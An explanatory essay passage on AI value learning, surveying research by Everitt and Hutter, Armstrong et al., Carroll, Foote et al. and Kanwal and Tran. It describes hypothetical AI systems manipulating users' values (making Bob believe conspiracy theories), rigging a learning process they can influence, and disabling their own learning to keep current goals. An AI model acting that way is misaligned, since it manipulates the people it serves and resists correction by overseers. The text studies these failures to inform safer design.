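An agent that scored every future only by its present beliefs about what is valuable would have a reason to avoid learning, because learning could change those beliefs and lead it to pursue different goals. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent might remove its own ability to learn. Their design lets the agent score outcomes by what it will believe later, but stops it from steering those beliefs.

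Even this agent can learn only what it already thinks possible. Bayes' rule multiplies the present probability of each utility function, so a function with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If a slave owner learned this way and was completely certain that slavery was right, no pamphlet could change his mind.

Revising values therefore requires some doubt, which a dishonest learner can exploit. Suppose the father thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that his daughter wants a house. Asking her openly is worth 4.06. The leading question is worth 10 if he scores it by what he will later believe, but only 0.1 if he scores it by what he believes now. So the rule about ease matters most when the easy goal is probably the wrong one.

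Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the learner will almost certainly be able to rig it. To prevent this, designers must define many things in advance. If the learner is supposed to ask a parent, for example, they must define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. But people often want to modify a learning process because they have found a mistake in those definitions.

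*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to score a system that can change the values of the person it serves. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system showed him enough of them to make him believe them, he would want more. The table gives five of the eight methods.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
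|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system accepts a loss of 100 to make him a believer, then gains 100 at every later step |
| Bob's at the end | His earlier objections don't count |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Bob's as he would have been without the system | The system can't help him improve beyond that |
| Bob's in every state he could reach | The system may have to do nothing |

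They found that each of the eight either could lead to undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Judging by a person's starting values can also make him miserable. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing. The present-values standard avoids this if he already cares whether his future self is miserable, as most people do.

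Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable. For example, if Bob at first disliked string quartets and the system taught him to love them, all the numbers could stay the same. To distinguish growth from manipulation, someone must therefore look beyond the numbers and judge how the system changed Bob.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting how far and how fast a system may change someone's values, compared with what would have happened otherwise. For a teaching system, the comparison might be with a human tutor. They would also forbid the system from increasing factual errors that affect what people want. These limits might well exclude the father's drug. But they could also exclude a pamphlet that changed a slave owner's mind in an afternoon, because they measure how much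 and how fast values change, not why. Kanwal and Tran accept that the comparison is a poor guide when people's values already reflect discrimination or addiction.

Their proposal also includes a test of whether a person endorses what has happened by the values she holds at the end. After the drug, the father would pass this test, so only the limits would protect him. Requiring him to endorse the change beforehand as well would protect him more directly.

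It can be hard to tell why someone's moral judgements changed, even with a detailed record of them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of people who relied on fewer features of each moral problem in later sessions. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, in which case a system that serves them should follow their later judgements. Or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case the system should give more weight to their earlier judgements. Considering fewer features is easier either way, so greater ease is no reason to prefer the later judgements.
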